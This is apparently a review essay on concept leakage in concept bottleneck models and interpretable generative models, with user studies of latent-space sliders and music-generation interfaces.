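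Adding unnamed units to hold extra information does not reliably keep it out of the named ones. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the task was to say whether at least two were true. Only two of the concepts had labels. Anyone who knows just those two has to guess whenever they disagree, which limits the AUC (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) to 0.875. A model with only two concept units reached 0.999, so those units had also encoded the third concept. When the model had an extra unnamed unit, the third concept did not reliably move there, and the unnamed unit sometimes held information about the two named concepts. Generators with an unknown channel therefore can't rely on spare capacity alone to separate the information.

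Passing on only a yes or no for each concept removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy then fell back to about 0.5 on tasks where the concepts were uninformative. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers to meaningless questions can describe the data fairly well if there are enough of them.

### Measuring leakage

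Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, because a leaky unit can still predict its concept correctly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that also encodes a person's basketball team. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of rendered shapes that each predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model kept its accuracy. The other scored 67 percentage points below what a head trained on the true concepts could reach, because its head had relied on something in the predictions other than the concepts.

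Parisini and colleagues propose a score for each unit *ĉ*, its true concept *c* and the answer *y*:

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

The score is 0.5 if the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, the true concept carries 0.3 bits of information about it, and the unit carries 0.8 bits. Across eight data sets, the average score's correlation with the accuracy lost under interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A companion score measures how much more information the units carry about one another than the true concepts carry about one another.

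*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead measures *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*), the information that the units *ĉ* add about the answer *y* beyond what the true concepts *c* give. The paper trains one classifier to predict *y* from *c* and another to predict it from both *c* and *ĉ*, then subtracts the second loss from the first. On artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount, but some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be.

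The second, conditional measure is safer in principle. Suppose a unit loses the 0.3 bits that its concept carries about the answer and gains 0.3 different bits. The subtraction in Parisini and colleagues' formula gives 0, while the conditional measure still detects the new information. Its weakness is that it depends on how good the two classifiers are.

Neither measure applies directly to a generator, because a generator has no single answer *y*. Information about anything in the picture can leak, so a researcher has to choose which features to look for.

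### Limiting a unit to its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the concept loss, which rewards a unit for containing all the information about its concept but does not penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

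Even a single number can encode more than the named property. For example, a unit might output 3.0 for a smiling face in front of a black background, 3.9 for one in front of a white background, and intermediate values for shades of grey. The outputs 3.0 and 3.9 convert to probabilities of 95% and 98%, which both correctly indicate a smile, but later layers can still recover the brightness of the background from the unit's output.

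Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds an information bottleneck to each unit that penalises whatever the unit contains beyond its concept, *I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ). In practice, each yes-or-no concept gets two targets, 3 for yes and −3 for no. The unit outputs a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the loss includes its KL divergence from a normal distribution centred on the target, which equals half the squared distance between the two means. In the example, the penalty is zero for the black background and ½ × 0.9² ≈ 0.4 for the white one. A VAE's KL term works the same way, but with one target for all examples instead of one for each value of the concept.

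To measure what other information remained in the units, Almudévar and colleagues chose features that were not on the concept list but might help with the task. They estimated the percentage by which the units reduce uncertainty about these features once the concepts are known. Each cell gives this percentage, followed by task accuracy.

| Images | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck, strictest setting |
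|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 35.0 / 100.0 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Rendered shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5 / 100.0 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.8 / 72.1 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 / 77.4 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

The results give stronger evidence that concept bottlenecks keep unlisted information than that the penalty removes it. An ordinary concept bottleneck kept much of this information on the artificial images, and on the photographs it kept nearly the same amount as a network with no concepts. The penalty removed all of this information on the artificial images but very little on the everyday objects. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot.

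The drop in accuracy in the first two rows is a good sign. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values reach 24.2% and 29.7% there, which is about as accurate as the concepts alone allow. With a weaker penalty on the rendered shapes, the percentage was already down to 2.5 while accuracy was still 100%. The units must have been carrying the answer itself, which was not among the features the test checked for.

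On birds and everyday objects, setting several concepts to their true values sometimes made an ordinary bottleneck less accurate, while minimal models improved. However, these models had no unknown channel. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one in future work, but their penalty on the named units would not stop that channel from holding copies of the same information.

### A counterexample to the orthogonality loss

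Ismail and colleagues use an orthogonality loss that penalizes cosine similarity between embeddings. A simple example shows that this loss can't guarantee an unknown channel free of copies.

Let *c* be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for an unsmiling one. Suppose the network has learned the concept embedding (*c*, 0) and the unknown embedding (0, *c*). Their dot product is *c* × 0 + 0 × *c* = 0, so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 0. But the second entry of the unknown embedding is *c*, which is enough to tell with certainty whether the face is smiling.

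Suppose the rest of the generator takes the smile from this copy. The images are correct, so the task loss doesn't penalize this, and the concept predictions can be perfect too. When a user removes the smile, the concept embedding changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but the unknown embedding stays at (0, 1), so the face keeps smiling. Steerability would be 0 even with every term in the loss at its best value.

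The loss can also penalize a harmless embedding. If the unknown embedding is (1, 0) for every face, it carries no information, but its absolute cosine similarity with (*c*, 0) is 1, the worst possible value. This happens because the loss compares the directions of two vectors within one example, while information depends on how the vectors vary across examples.

The orthogonality loss is still useful in practice, since removing it lowered steerability. It may well discourage the most direct kind of copying. But a loss of zero is not evidence that the unknown channel is free of the concept, and Ismail and colleagues list concept leakage as a limitation.

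### What would rule out the copy

A penalty on correlation across examples, such as the one Madsen and colleagues use between known and unknown concepts, would detect this copy, because the first entry of one vector and the second entry of the other have a correlation of 1. But it would miss a copy in which the unknown channel holds 2 or −2 at random for smiling faces, and 1 or −1 at random for the others. The channel's average is 0 in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with the concept, but its absolute value still shows whether the face is smiling. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage of this general kind in a trained network. After a method had removed the correlations between the network's concept dimensions, the researchers could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions.

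Full independence would rule out every copy. The usual way to approach it is to train an adversary, as in a Fader Network, but this adds a second network and a weight that is difficult to set. An adversary's failure also shows only that that network didn't detect a copy. Independence also removes information that is correlated with the named property. Cheekbones tend to rise when people smile, so an unknown channel that reveals nothing about smiling can't fully describe the cheekbones.

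Intervention training works on the decoder instead. During training, Kulkarni and colleagues randomly swap concept scores and leave the unknown channel unchanged. In the counterexample, a generator that relied on the copy in that channel would never produce the new concept, so its loss would stay high. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this encourages the unknown channel not to encode the named concepts. Strictly, the loss only encourages the decoder to ignore any copy there, but that is enough for control. Intervention training needs extra passes through the generator and a classifier good enough to evaluate the results. It also doesn't guarantee control, since swapping concept scores in the trained model still failed more than half the time on CelebA.

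The effect of replacing concept values during training depends on which values are used. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recommends replacing a classifier's predicted concepts with the true ones during training and minimizing the error in the final answer. This increased training time by about 10% in one model. But the true value differs from a copy only if the network predicted the concept incorrectly. If a generator's unknown channel already holds the correct value, the copy and the true label would agree, and the decoder could go on using either. Kulkarni and colleagues' swaps deliberately make the two differ.

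Espinosa Zarlenga argues more broadly that some leakage is desirable. A list of concepts is rarely complete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. The extra information should survive an intervention, and each concept's own contribution should stay where a user can change it. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. When trained under interventions, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the concepts, and predicted the concepts about as well as the limited model did. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the limited model, compared with 2.0 without training under interventions.

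Generators clearly need extra information, since a model without an unknown channel produced poor images. The evidence that such leakage is harmless is less convincing. Good results under intervention show that a user can steer the model, but Parisini and colleagues point out that among models with richer concept embeddings, those with more leakage can respond better to interventions. A model can therefore be easy to correct even when its concept values poorly explain how it reached an answer.

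### The name and the measure

Even a dimension with no leakage follows only the measurement that training used. If that measurement differs from what the name suggests, the dimension differs in the same way. Consistency and restrictiveness don't prevent this, because both assume a correct way to measure the property, and in practice training uses a formula or a classifier instead.

For concepts, the label often comes from another model. Kulkarni and colleagues use classifiers or CLIP, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* uses CLIP to choose among all the names on the user's list. This lets users add any concept without human labels, but "smiling" then means that CLIP scores that name as a good match for the image. The meaning may also depend on which other names are on the list.

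A unit can have high concept accuracy even if it detects the wrong property. Suppose that half of 1,000 faces smile, and that teeth are visible in 450 of the smiling faces and 50 of the others. A unit that detects teeth agrees with the smile labels for 900 faces. Its concept accuracy of 90% makes it look like a good smile unit, but changing its value bares or hides the teeth. A separate classifier would normally catch this mistake, but one trained on the same photographs may also detect teeth, in which case it would count a snarl as a smile. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which proposed the design for classifiers, warned that a model relying on spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set.

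One way to check this is to see which part of the image a concept depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues did this for a bird classifier using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a unit most. The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour didn't focus on the leg. They caution that saliency maps may be the wrong tool for concept units.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a generator for this check. Their model, GenCBM, encodes a medical image into the latent space of a StyleGAN and predicts the concepts from there. To see what a concept responds to, the program does the following:

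1. It moves the latent vector along the concept's direction by a series of larger and larger steps and generates an image at each.
2. It subtracts the unchanged reconstruction from each image and keeps the pixels that changed most, at most 5% of them.
3. It marks the pixels that appear in at least five of the resulting maps.

A doctor who sees the marks for a lung abnormality fall on a shoulder would have good reason to distrust the concept, and a bare probability doesn't offer that check. But the check can't separate concepts that share a location, such as a smile and visible teeth. It also hides some of the most important evidence of leakage. If moving a concept altered the whole image slightly, each map would still show a small region, because it keeps only the top 5%. Changes that appear only at larger steps can also drop out in the vote. Fang and colleagues designed it that way because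 large steps tend to alter correlated features too.

GenCBM predicted concepts about as well as earlier models, with an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 63% on 3,611 skin images and 39% on chest X-rays. Fang and colleagues support their claim that it locates concepts more precisely with example images but no score. They could have made a direct comparison, because the skin images come with human markings of where each concept appears.

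## Do people understand a model better when its dimensions have clear meanings?

Disentanglement scores are computed without human participants. In the most direct experiment with people, Ross and colleagues compared models whose dimensions had clear meanings with models whose dimensions did not.

### Matching a target

The participant sees two images that a generative model produced from two randomly chosen latent vectors. One image is the target. The participant adjusts the other with sliders, one for each latent dimension, until the two images match. Some setting of the sliders always reproduces the target exactly, because the same model produced both images. The sliders are numbered but not named.

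A percentage on the screen shows how closely the images match. The participant succeeds at a 90% match, or at 75% for handwritten digits, where pilot users felt that the images were already close enough. After 30 seconds without success (45 for the digits), the participant may skip to the next target. The program records every slider movement, so it can measure how far the sliders travelled and how much error built up along the way, as well as the share of targets completed.

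Ross and colleagues call this task interactive reconstruction. They expected that people could do some of it by trial and error but would succeed more often and more efficiently if they knew what the sliders meant. Someone who has learned that slider 2 sets the size and slider 4 sets the horizontal position can set each slider just once.

Their other arguments for the task come from research on learning and design. The task shows the whole model at once, including how the dimensions combine, whereas a latent traversal shows one dimension at a time. It also gives immediate feedback. Finally, people have to engage with the model to do the task, whereas they can ignore an explanation shown beside a multiple-choice question, which is a known weakness of such tests.

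For comparison, they built a task of that more usual kind. The participant sees one output and guesses whether a dimension's value is low, medium or high, so random guessing is right a third of the time. To help, the screen shows either latent traversals or groups of example outputs with low, medium and high values. The program reveals the right answer after each guess.

### Shapes and curves

The first experiment used two data sets, each generated from five known factors, so that it could include models whose interpretability was not in doubt. The dSprites set contains simple white shapes on black that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines contains curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. The "true factors" model uses the five factors as its dimensions, so every dimension is tied to a property. An ordinary autoencoder and a VAE each had to learn their own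 five dimensions.

Ninety crowdworkers were split into six groups of 15, one for each combination of data set and task (reconstruction, guessing with traversals, or guessing with examples). Each worker used all three models in random order. The table gives the average results, along with each model's mutual information gap (MIG). The guesses in the last column come from the guessing task with examples.

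| Data and model | MIG | Targets completed | Difficulty, 1 to 7 | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 61% |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 76% |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 75% |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 81% |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 67% |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 65% |

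People's success at reconstruction differed clearly between the models. Each percentage comes from only 15 people with five targets per model, but the gap between the autoencoder and the true factors is far too large to be chance on either data set. Even with the true factors, people missed a quarter of the dSprites targets.

The models rank in the same order by MIG as by people's performance, but the differences in MIG bear little relation to the differences in performance. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG was barely better than the autoencoder's, yet people completed more than three times as many targets with the VAE. One of the three participants in a pilot study, thinking aloud while working, found that one slider changed the shape's size and two others moved it diagonally. A dimension that moves a shape diagonally is entangled by the usual definition, but a person can still learn to use it.

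The guessing task did not separate the models, and on Sinelines people guessed better with the autoencoder than with the true factors. Comments from pilot participants help explain why. They chose the group of pictures on the screen that looked most like the output, without forming any idea of what the dimension did. On Sinelines, the autoencoder's examples of high and low values were sometimes so uniform that matching the output to a group was trivially easy.

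Some of the true factors were also hard to guess. Rotation is circular, so its highest and lowest values look nearly the same. Accuracy was close to the one-third expected by chance for rotation and for the phase of the sine wave, but close to 100% for shape, size and slope.

When shown latent traversals, workers did almost perfectly on vertical position but struggled with horizontal position, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. The layout may therefore also affect how researchers judge a dimension from its traversal.

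### Handwritten digits

The second experiment used handwritten digits, which have no complete list of true factors, so it compared learning methods. Each of the seven models had 15 new crowdworkers, 105 in total, and each worker had seven targets. The most heavily supervised model was a β-TCVAE that also received the digit labels in training. Its users chose the digit with a row of buttons and controlled everything else with the usual sliders. The last column adds up the difference between the image and the target over the whole attempt, in thousands, so lower is better.

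| Model | Sliders | Targets completed | Difficulty, 1 to 7 | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 72% | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and therefore set a strict threshold of *p* < 0.00011. With five sliders, the difference in accumulated error between the autoencoder and the labelled model met this threshold. The difference in completion, 38% against 72%, just missed it (*p* = 0.0006) but is still good evidence. The advantage of the plain β-TCVAE over the autoencoder is much less certain, as a simple calculation from the published averages gives a *p* of roughly 0.01.

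The results leave out everyone who failed on all seven targets, which removed 58% of the people who used the ten-slider autoencoder but only 12% of those who used the ten-slider labelled model. These exclusions made the autoencoder look better than it was. If we count the excluded people as completing nothing, the completion rate falls from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder and from 71% to about 62% for the labelled model, so the gap widens. These corrected rates are not exact either, because some of the excluded people had probably given up at once, and a few who used InfoGAN or the labelled model never noticed that they could press the buttons.

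Ten students also worked on the digits while thinking aloud, five with five sliders and five with ten. Each used the autoencoder, the plain β-TCVAE and the labelled model, and could type a name next to each control. No slider in the five-slider autoencoder received more than one name. For the labelled model, four of the five people named the buttons, as "number", "class" or "digit" (twice), and all five gave one of the sliders a name related to rotation or skew. People also gave the plain β-TCVAE's sliders many names, but several described one digit turning into another, such as "6-7" and "3-5-6", so the sliders evidently mixed the identity of the digit with its style.

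All ten students also found the five-slider labelled model easier to understand than the autoencoder, though none claimed to understand the labelled model completely. When they rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant, the labelled model averaged 3.6 and the autoencoder 1.4.

With ten sliders, the rating for the labelled model fell to 2.4. Crowdworkers completed almost as many targets with ten sliders as with five, but several of the ten did almost nothing, and the students named these "nothing", "ignore" or "little". These users had perhaps six or seven sliders to learn, so the result is limited evidence that people can manage ten.

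### Understanding or an easier search?

People might complete more targets with a disentangled model simply because trial and error works better on it. Someone could move a slider, watch the percentage, stop when it peaks and go on to the next slider, without learning what any of them does. The students did this with models they didn't understand. One found it less demanding than trying to work out the meanings, since it left enough attention to hold a conversation.

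Ross and colleagues accept that easier search may have played some part. They note that the autoencoder reproduces real digits most accurately, which implies that it can generate a wider variety of images and so gives its users more possibilities to search through. By the same reasoning, the plain β-TCVAE should be the easiest to search because it is the least accurate, but people did better with the more accurate labelled model. On Sinelines, people did best with the true-factors model, even though it reproduces every curve perfectly.

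This shows that the arrangement of the sliders matters as well as the size of the search. In the toy digit model with one slider for thickness and one for slant, suppose the mismatch with the target is 9*t*² + *s*², where *t* and *s* are the distances of the two sliders from their correct settings. Thickness counts for more because it changes more pixels. A user who minimises the mismatch one slider at a time reaches the target in two moves. If the sliders control the rotated dimensions instead, each move leaves the adjusted slider 80% as far from its correct setting as the other slider is from its own. Starting with both sliders one unit away, the user is still more than a tenth of a unit off on both after ten moves. The two models can produce exactly the same images, and neither user needs to know anything about thickness or slant.

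What people said and how they improved are better evidence that they understood the model. Students who understood the sliders of the labelled model reported that they knew which one to use and which way to move it before touching it. Several people independently gave the same slider similar names, which trial and error alone wouldn't produce. Crowdworkers also improved most consistently between their first and last targets with the true-factors and labelled models. With the autoencoders they sometimes got worse, perhaps because they gave up. If people had only learned to operate the interface, they should have improved with every model. However, people who rely on trial and error may also get quicker at it with the models where it works well.

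I think the experiment shows that clear meanings helped people understand these models, but we can't tell from the completion rates how much of the improvement came from understanding. The clearest signs of understanding came from a few computer science students, and the crowdworkers did not have to explain or predict anything. If participants had to say what a slider would do before moving it, they could not succeed just by watching a percentage.

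Eight of the ten students said that the percentage didn't match how similar the digits looked, so some of the failures may have had little to do with the model. The models were also all small, with at most ten sliders and very simple images or curves. Ross and colleagues suspect that nobody could hold the meanings of a hundred dimensions in mind unless only a few mattered at a time.

### A tied dimension without a name

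The two versions of the β-TCVAE offer the most useful comparison for tied dimensions because they differ mainly in the digit labels. Completion rose from 62% to 72% when the digit's identity was tied to its own control, but with 15 people per model, that difference could easily be chance. The drop in difficulty from 5.0 to 3.4 is more convincing. Judging by the names students gave the sliders, the task probably became easier because the sliders no longer had to control the digit as well as its style.

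But only the digit's identity was tied to a named property. The model learned the dimensions for thickness, rotation and width without labels, and people had to discover what they did. The labelled model also had one more control than the plain model, which could change a 3 to a 7 in a single click. This may have made the target much easier to match, regardless of how well the user understood the model.

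The sliders also had no names when people began. Even when the sliders controlled the true factors, users had to find out by experiment which one changed the size. So the study compares dimensions that are easy to name with dimensions that are hard to name. It doesn't show how much the name itself adds, because it doesn't compare a slider marked "size" with an unmarked slider that does the same thing.

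Naming a dimension could save users from having to explore what it does. It could also mislead them if the dimension changes more than its name suggests. Someone who reads "rhythmic complexity" on a slider may never notice that it also adds notes, whereas someone with an unlabeled slider has to look at what changes. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how well the slider changes the named property without changing others.

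### More sliders, and pictures in place of names

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) used a similar matching task with a much more realistic generator, StyleGAN2, which produces photographs of faces. They kept the model the same and varied the controls. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the model's latent vectors vary most, and their sliders followed those directions. Nobody had named these directions or tied them to properties.

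Each of the 138 participants completed 14 tasks, one for each combination of slider count (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10) and slider type (plain or filmstrip). Filmstrip sliders showed five small preview images along the slider, so users could see what would happen before moving it. The previews changed whenever any slider moved. The screen didn't show a percentage, because some of the participants in the earlier study had watched only that number and ignored the sliders. Participants had no time limit and decided for themselves when they were done.

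Each extra slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and the time by about 23 seconds. The increases in actions compound, so under the fitted model, people would take roughly five times as many actions with ten plain sliders as with one. With more sliders, people also ended further from the target and found individual sliders harder to interpret. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once, though they expect people could handle more if the dimensions were easier to interpret.

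Adding sliders may have made the task harder partly because the later sliders had subtler effects. The first slider controlled the direction with the most variation, the second controlled the direction with the next most, and so on. The tasks also always went from few sliders to many, so people were more practised, but perhaps also more tired, when they reached the difficult ones.

With plain sliders, people tended to start at the top and try each one, often moving away from the target at first to see what a slider did. With filmstrip previews, they went straight to the slider that looked useful, overshot less and needed fewer actions. The number of actions also stopped growing beyond about four sliders. Yet people were not significantly faster or more accurate with the previews. Looking at up to 50 small pictures takes time, and the previews took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to update.

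Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly give people "interaction knowledge", which lets them use a system effectively without necessarily being able to explain it. Of the 78 participants who suggested improvements, 35% asked for the sliders to be labelled with properties such as age, hair and brightness. These requests are evidence that people want labels, but they don't show that labels would improve understanding.

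A more recent experiment also left the sliders unnamed, but made their meaning depend on the user's position in the latent space. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent space of an animal-picture generator into neighbourhoods and computes separate directions of variation within each. These directions fit nearby images more closely than a single set for the whole space does. Fifteen students matched six target images with this interface and six with the filmstrips, using eight dimensions in each.

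Participants were about equally accurate with both interfaces, but needed more actions and more time with the new one. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that local directions improve users' understanding of the latent space. Their evidence is thin, because they assessed understanding only by asking for comments, and participants described both interfaces as somewhat opaque. People had trouble when one slider changed several features or when two sliders had overlapping effects, and some again suggested labels. A direction that fits its neighbourhood of the latent space better is also harder to name, because it may mean something else in another neighbourhood.

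Dang and colleagues proposed combining their experiment with the earlier one by varying both the sliders and how disentangled the model is. Such a study could also name half of the sliders and ask people to predict the next image, which would separate the effect of a dimension having a clear meaning from the effect of people being told that meaning.

### Controls with names

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) has since tested named sliders with a language model, although it names the dimensions only after finding them. The model writes 30 versions of a text the user requests, such as a description of a thunderstorm. A program then finds up to three directions in which the model's internal activations differ most between versions. A second language model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name, such as "Vividness" or "Formality". Moving a slider steers the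 activations along its direction while the first model rewrites the text.

Sixteen people revised five texts with these sliders and five by typing instructions. They found the sliders less mentally demanding (a median rating of 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for typing) and spent less time on each text (an average of 3.2 minutes, compared with 5.7), but felt about equally successful with both methods. They also agreed that the names described the changes accurately and that the text changed as they expected, with a median of 5 on both questions.

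Participants were less sure that a slider changed only what its name described, with a median rating of 4.5, not reliably above the neutral 4. So people could find the names helpful and still notice side effects. They may have noticed these effects because the interface could highlight every changed word, a feature 13 of the 16 used. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names, because the alternative was typing instructions rather than using the same sliders without names.

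The ratings also record what people believed about the sliders, not whether they could predict the result. Such beliefs can be wrong. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) found that creative professionals' confidence in their understanding of image generators did not match their actual understanding. Tests of generators with built-in concepts haven't measured whether people can predict the result either. The user study by Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, asked only which images matched a concept, so a worker could answer every question correctly without knowing that the concept was built into the generator.

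Some experiments with classifiers do compare named concepts with no concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two, with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the classifier's answer, the third also saw which of six named concepts the classifier had detected, and the fourth could also change those concepts and see how the answer changed. Each person judged ten items, and the classifier was wrong on two of them.

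For the emails, people with no help were right 76% of the time. Seeing the classifier's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing the concepts as well raised it to 83%, whether or not people could change them. The three groups with help did not differ significantly. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw concepts they couldn't change. This fits the idea that names help people notice a mistake, although the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047).

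Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts improved on the bare answer only if the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people actively changed them. The evidence for the last condition is weaker than for the others, because participants chose whether to change the concepts, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 skin specialists diagnose photographs and 104 other people play blackjack, with concept bottleneck classifiers as advisers. Concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not make them significantly more accurate. Agreement is a poor measure of understanding, since a person who trusts the model blindly always agrees with it, and the researchers found that trust was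 sometimes misplaced. They also report that people had to interact with a model repeatedly to understand how it made decisions. Many never did, and only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could change the concepts tried to.

It is unclear how far these results apply to generators. The classifiers for emails and sparrows based their answers only on six named concepts, so a person who learned how each concept affected the answer knew how the classifier got from the concepts to its answer. If a generator has an unknown channel, a user who knows what every named control means may still be unable to predict what the face will look like.

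## What do systems built for music, medicine, images and text show about their users?

Researchers who tie dimensions to properties often have particular users in mind, such as musicians or heart specialists. Good scores for the dimensions don't show that these users benefit, and few researchers have tested whether the users do. In the tests that involved people, participants said how they felt about a tool, whether a face was smiling, or whether a name suited a list of words. None of the main tests required participants to predict what the model would do.

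### Two pads for one bar of music

In *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues (2023) built a web page that lets people play with MeasureVAE, the model of single bars that the same group later trained on four kinds of music. They trained it on 20,000 Irish folk melodies and applied the pairwise penalty to four of its 256 latent dimensions, to tie them to rhythmic complexity, note range, note density and the average jump in pitch between neighbouring notes.

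The interpretability score was 0.80 for rhythmic complexity, 0.91 for the average jump and 0.99 for the other two properties. In a model without the penalty, all four scores were below 0.001. The scores probably come from the same four dimensions in both models. If so, the contrast is less impressive than it looks, because without the penalty nothing in training favors placing the number of notes in one of those four dimensions rather than in any of the other 252.

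The page has two square pads. The user drags a red dot on the left pad to change rhythmic complexity and note range, and one on the right pad to change note density and the average jump. A white dot marks the original bar's position. The page plays the new bar and draws it next to the original so the user can compare them.

The pads retrieve stored results. The researchers took ten evenly spaced values for each of the four tied dimensions, giving 10,000 combinations, and kept the other 252 dimensions at the original bar's values. They decoded every combination in advance, so a user explores 10,000 variations on a single bar.

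The researchers made the range of each pad slightly wider than the range of values that the training melodies take in the tied dimensions. This is sensible because the pairwise penalty doesn't set a scale for those dimensions, a gap that Pettenò and colleagues later blamed for poor control. But a full grid also contains combinations that hardly occur in real music. Each pad can display a map of how many training examples lie near each point, so the user can see which settings are unusual. The maps can't show whether a pairing of rhythmic complexity with note density is unusual, because those two properties, which were strongly correlated in Pati and Lerch's folk melodies, are on different pads.

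Two further maps on each pad show the property as measured in the decoded bars. These measurements test whether the pad controls the property, and the values rise along the right axes. However, the maps are based on the other pad's original setting, so they can become wrong as soon as the user moves that pad. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues suggest maps that update as a future improvement.

Nobody tested the page with users. The researchers rated how much common ground a person could establish with the system, on a scale adapted from research on conversation. They had put 76 of 87 papers on AI music at its lowest stage. They placed their own system near the top, where a person can predict possible next steps, based on their own judgment of the design. *Explainable AI for the Arts* (Bryan-Kinns, 2023) puts the same tool at stage 2 or 3 on a scale that goes up to 4. A prediction test with musicians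 would be better evidence than either rating, and the original paper calls for studies with users of varied musical knowledge.

Such a study would also need a better comparison. The group built a second page for the model without the penalty, but changing its four dimensions has almost no effect on the music. People would surely prefer the tied version, if only because its controls change the music. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues suggest giving the second page the four directions in which the latent vectors vary most, much as *GANSlider* did for faces. Both pages would then have working controls, but only the tied version's would have a musical meaning.

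The group's later work brought in musicians. Bryan-Kinns reports that the tool had become a plug-in for ordinary music software and that tests with musicians were under way, but gives no results. In *Using Incongruous Genres to Explore Music Making with AI Generated Content*, Bryan-Kinns, Noel-Hirst and Ford present two first-person accounts by musician-researchers who work in punk and glitch, a style of electronic music. They used an interactive system trained on Irish folk music, a deliberately poor match for their genres. The accounts raise issues of control, ambiguity and trust, and describe how the musicians changed their own practice in response to the output. Such accounts are useful for learning how a tool fits into someone's work, but they are little help in deciding whether named dimensions make a model easier to understand. There is no version without names to compare, and a musician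 who is also a researcher may know far more about the model than most users.

### Labelled sliders without tied dimensions

Novices have tested labelled sliders for music in a system that works quite differently. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020), in *Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models*, built an editor called Cococo. Its model, Coconet, fills gaps in two-bar, four-voice pieces in the style of Bach. For each missing note, the model assigns a probability to each of 46 pitches. The sliders change these probabilities before the program draws a pitch at random.

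One slider runs from "conventional" to "surprising" and sets the temperature *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose only two pitches are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At *T* = ½ the more likely pitch's probability rises to 0.94, and at *T* = 2 it drops to 0.67. The slider covers temperatures from ⅛ to 2, with ½ in the middle, so even the middle setting is more conventional than the unaltered model, where *T* = 1.

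The other slider runs from happy to sad. At each moment, the program finds the major chord (for happy) or minor chord (for sad) to which the model gives the highest probability, and makes that chord's notes more probable. Louie and colleagues call this a soft prior because the model's original probabilities still affect the choice of notes.

Neither slider uses a latent dimension or requires retraining. The designers wrote the rule that links each slider to the notes, so they knew its direction in advance, whereas a model has to learn the link for a tied dimension. However, the same slider setting gives different notes each time, while a position on the MeasureVAE pads always gives the same bar. Both systems use rough stand-ins for the properties they name, such as a major chord for happiness and a formula for rhythmic complexity.

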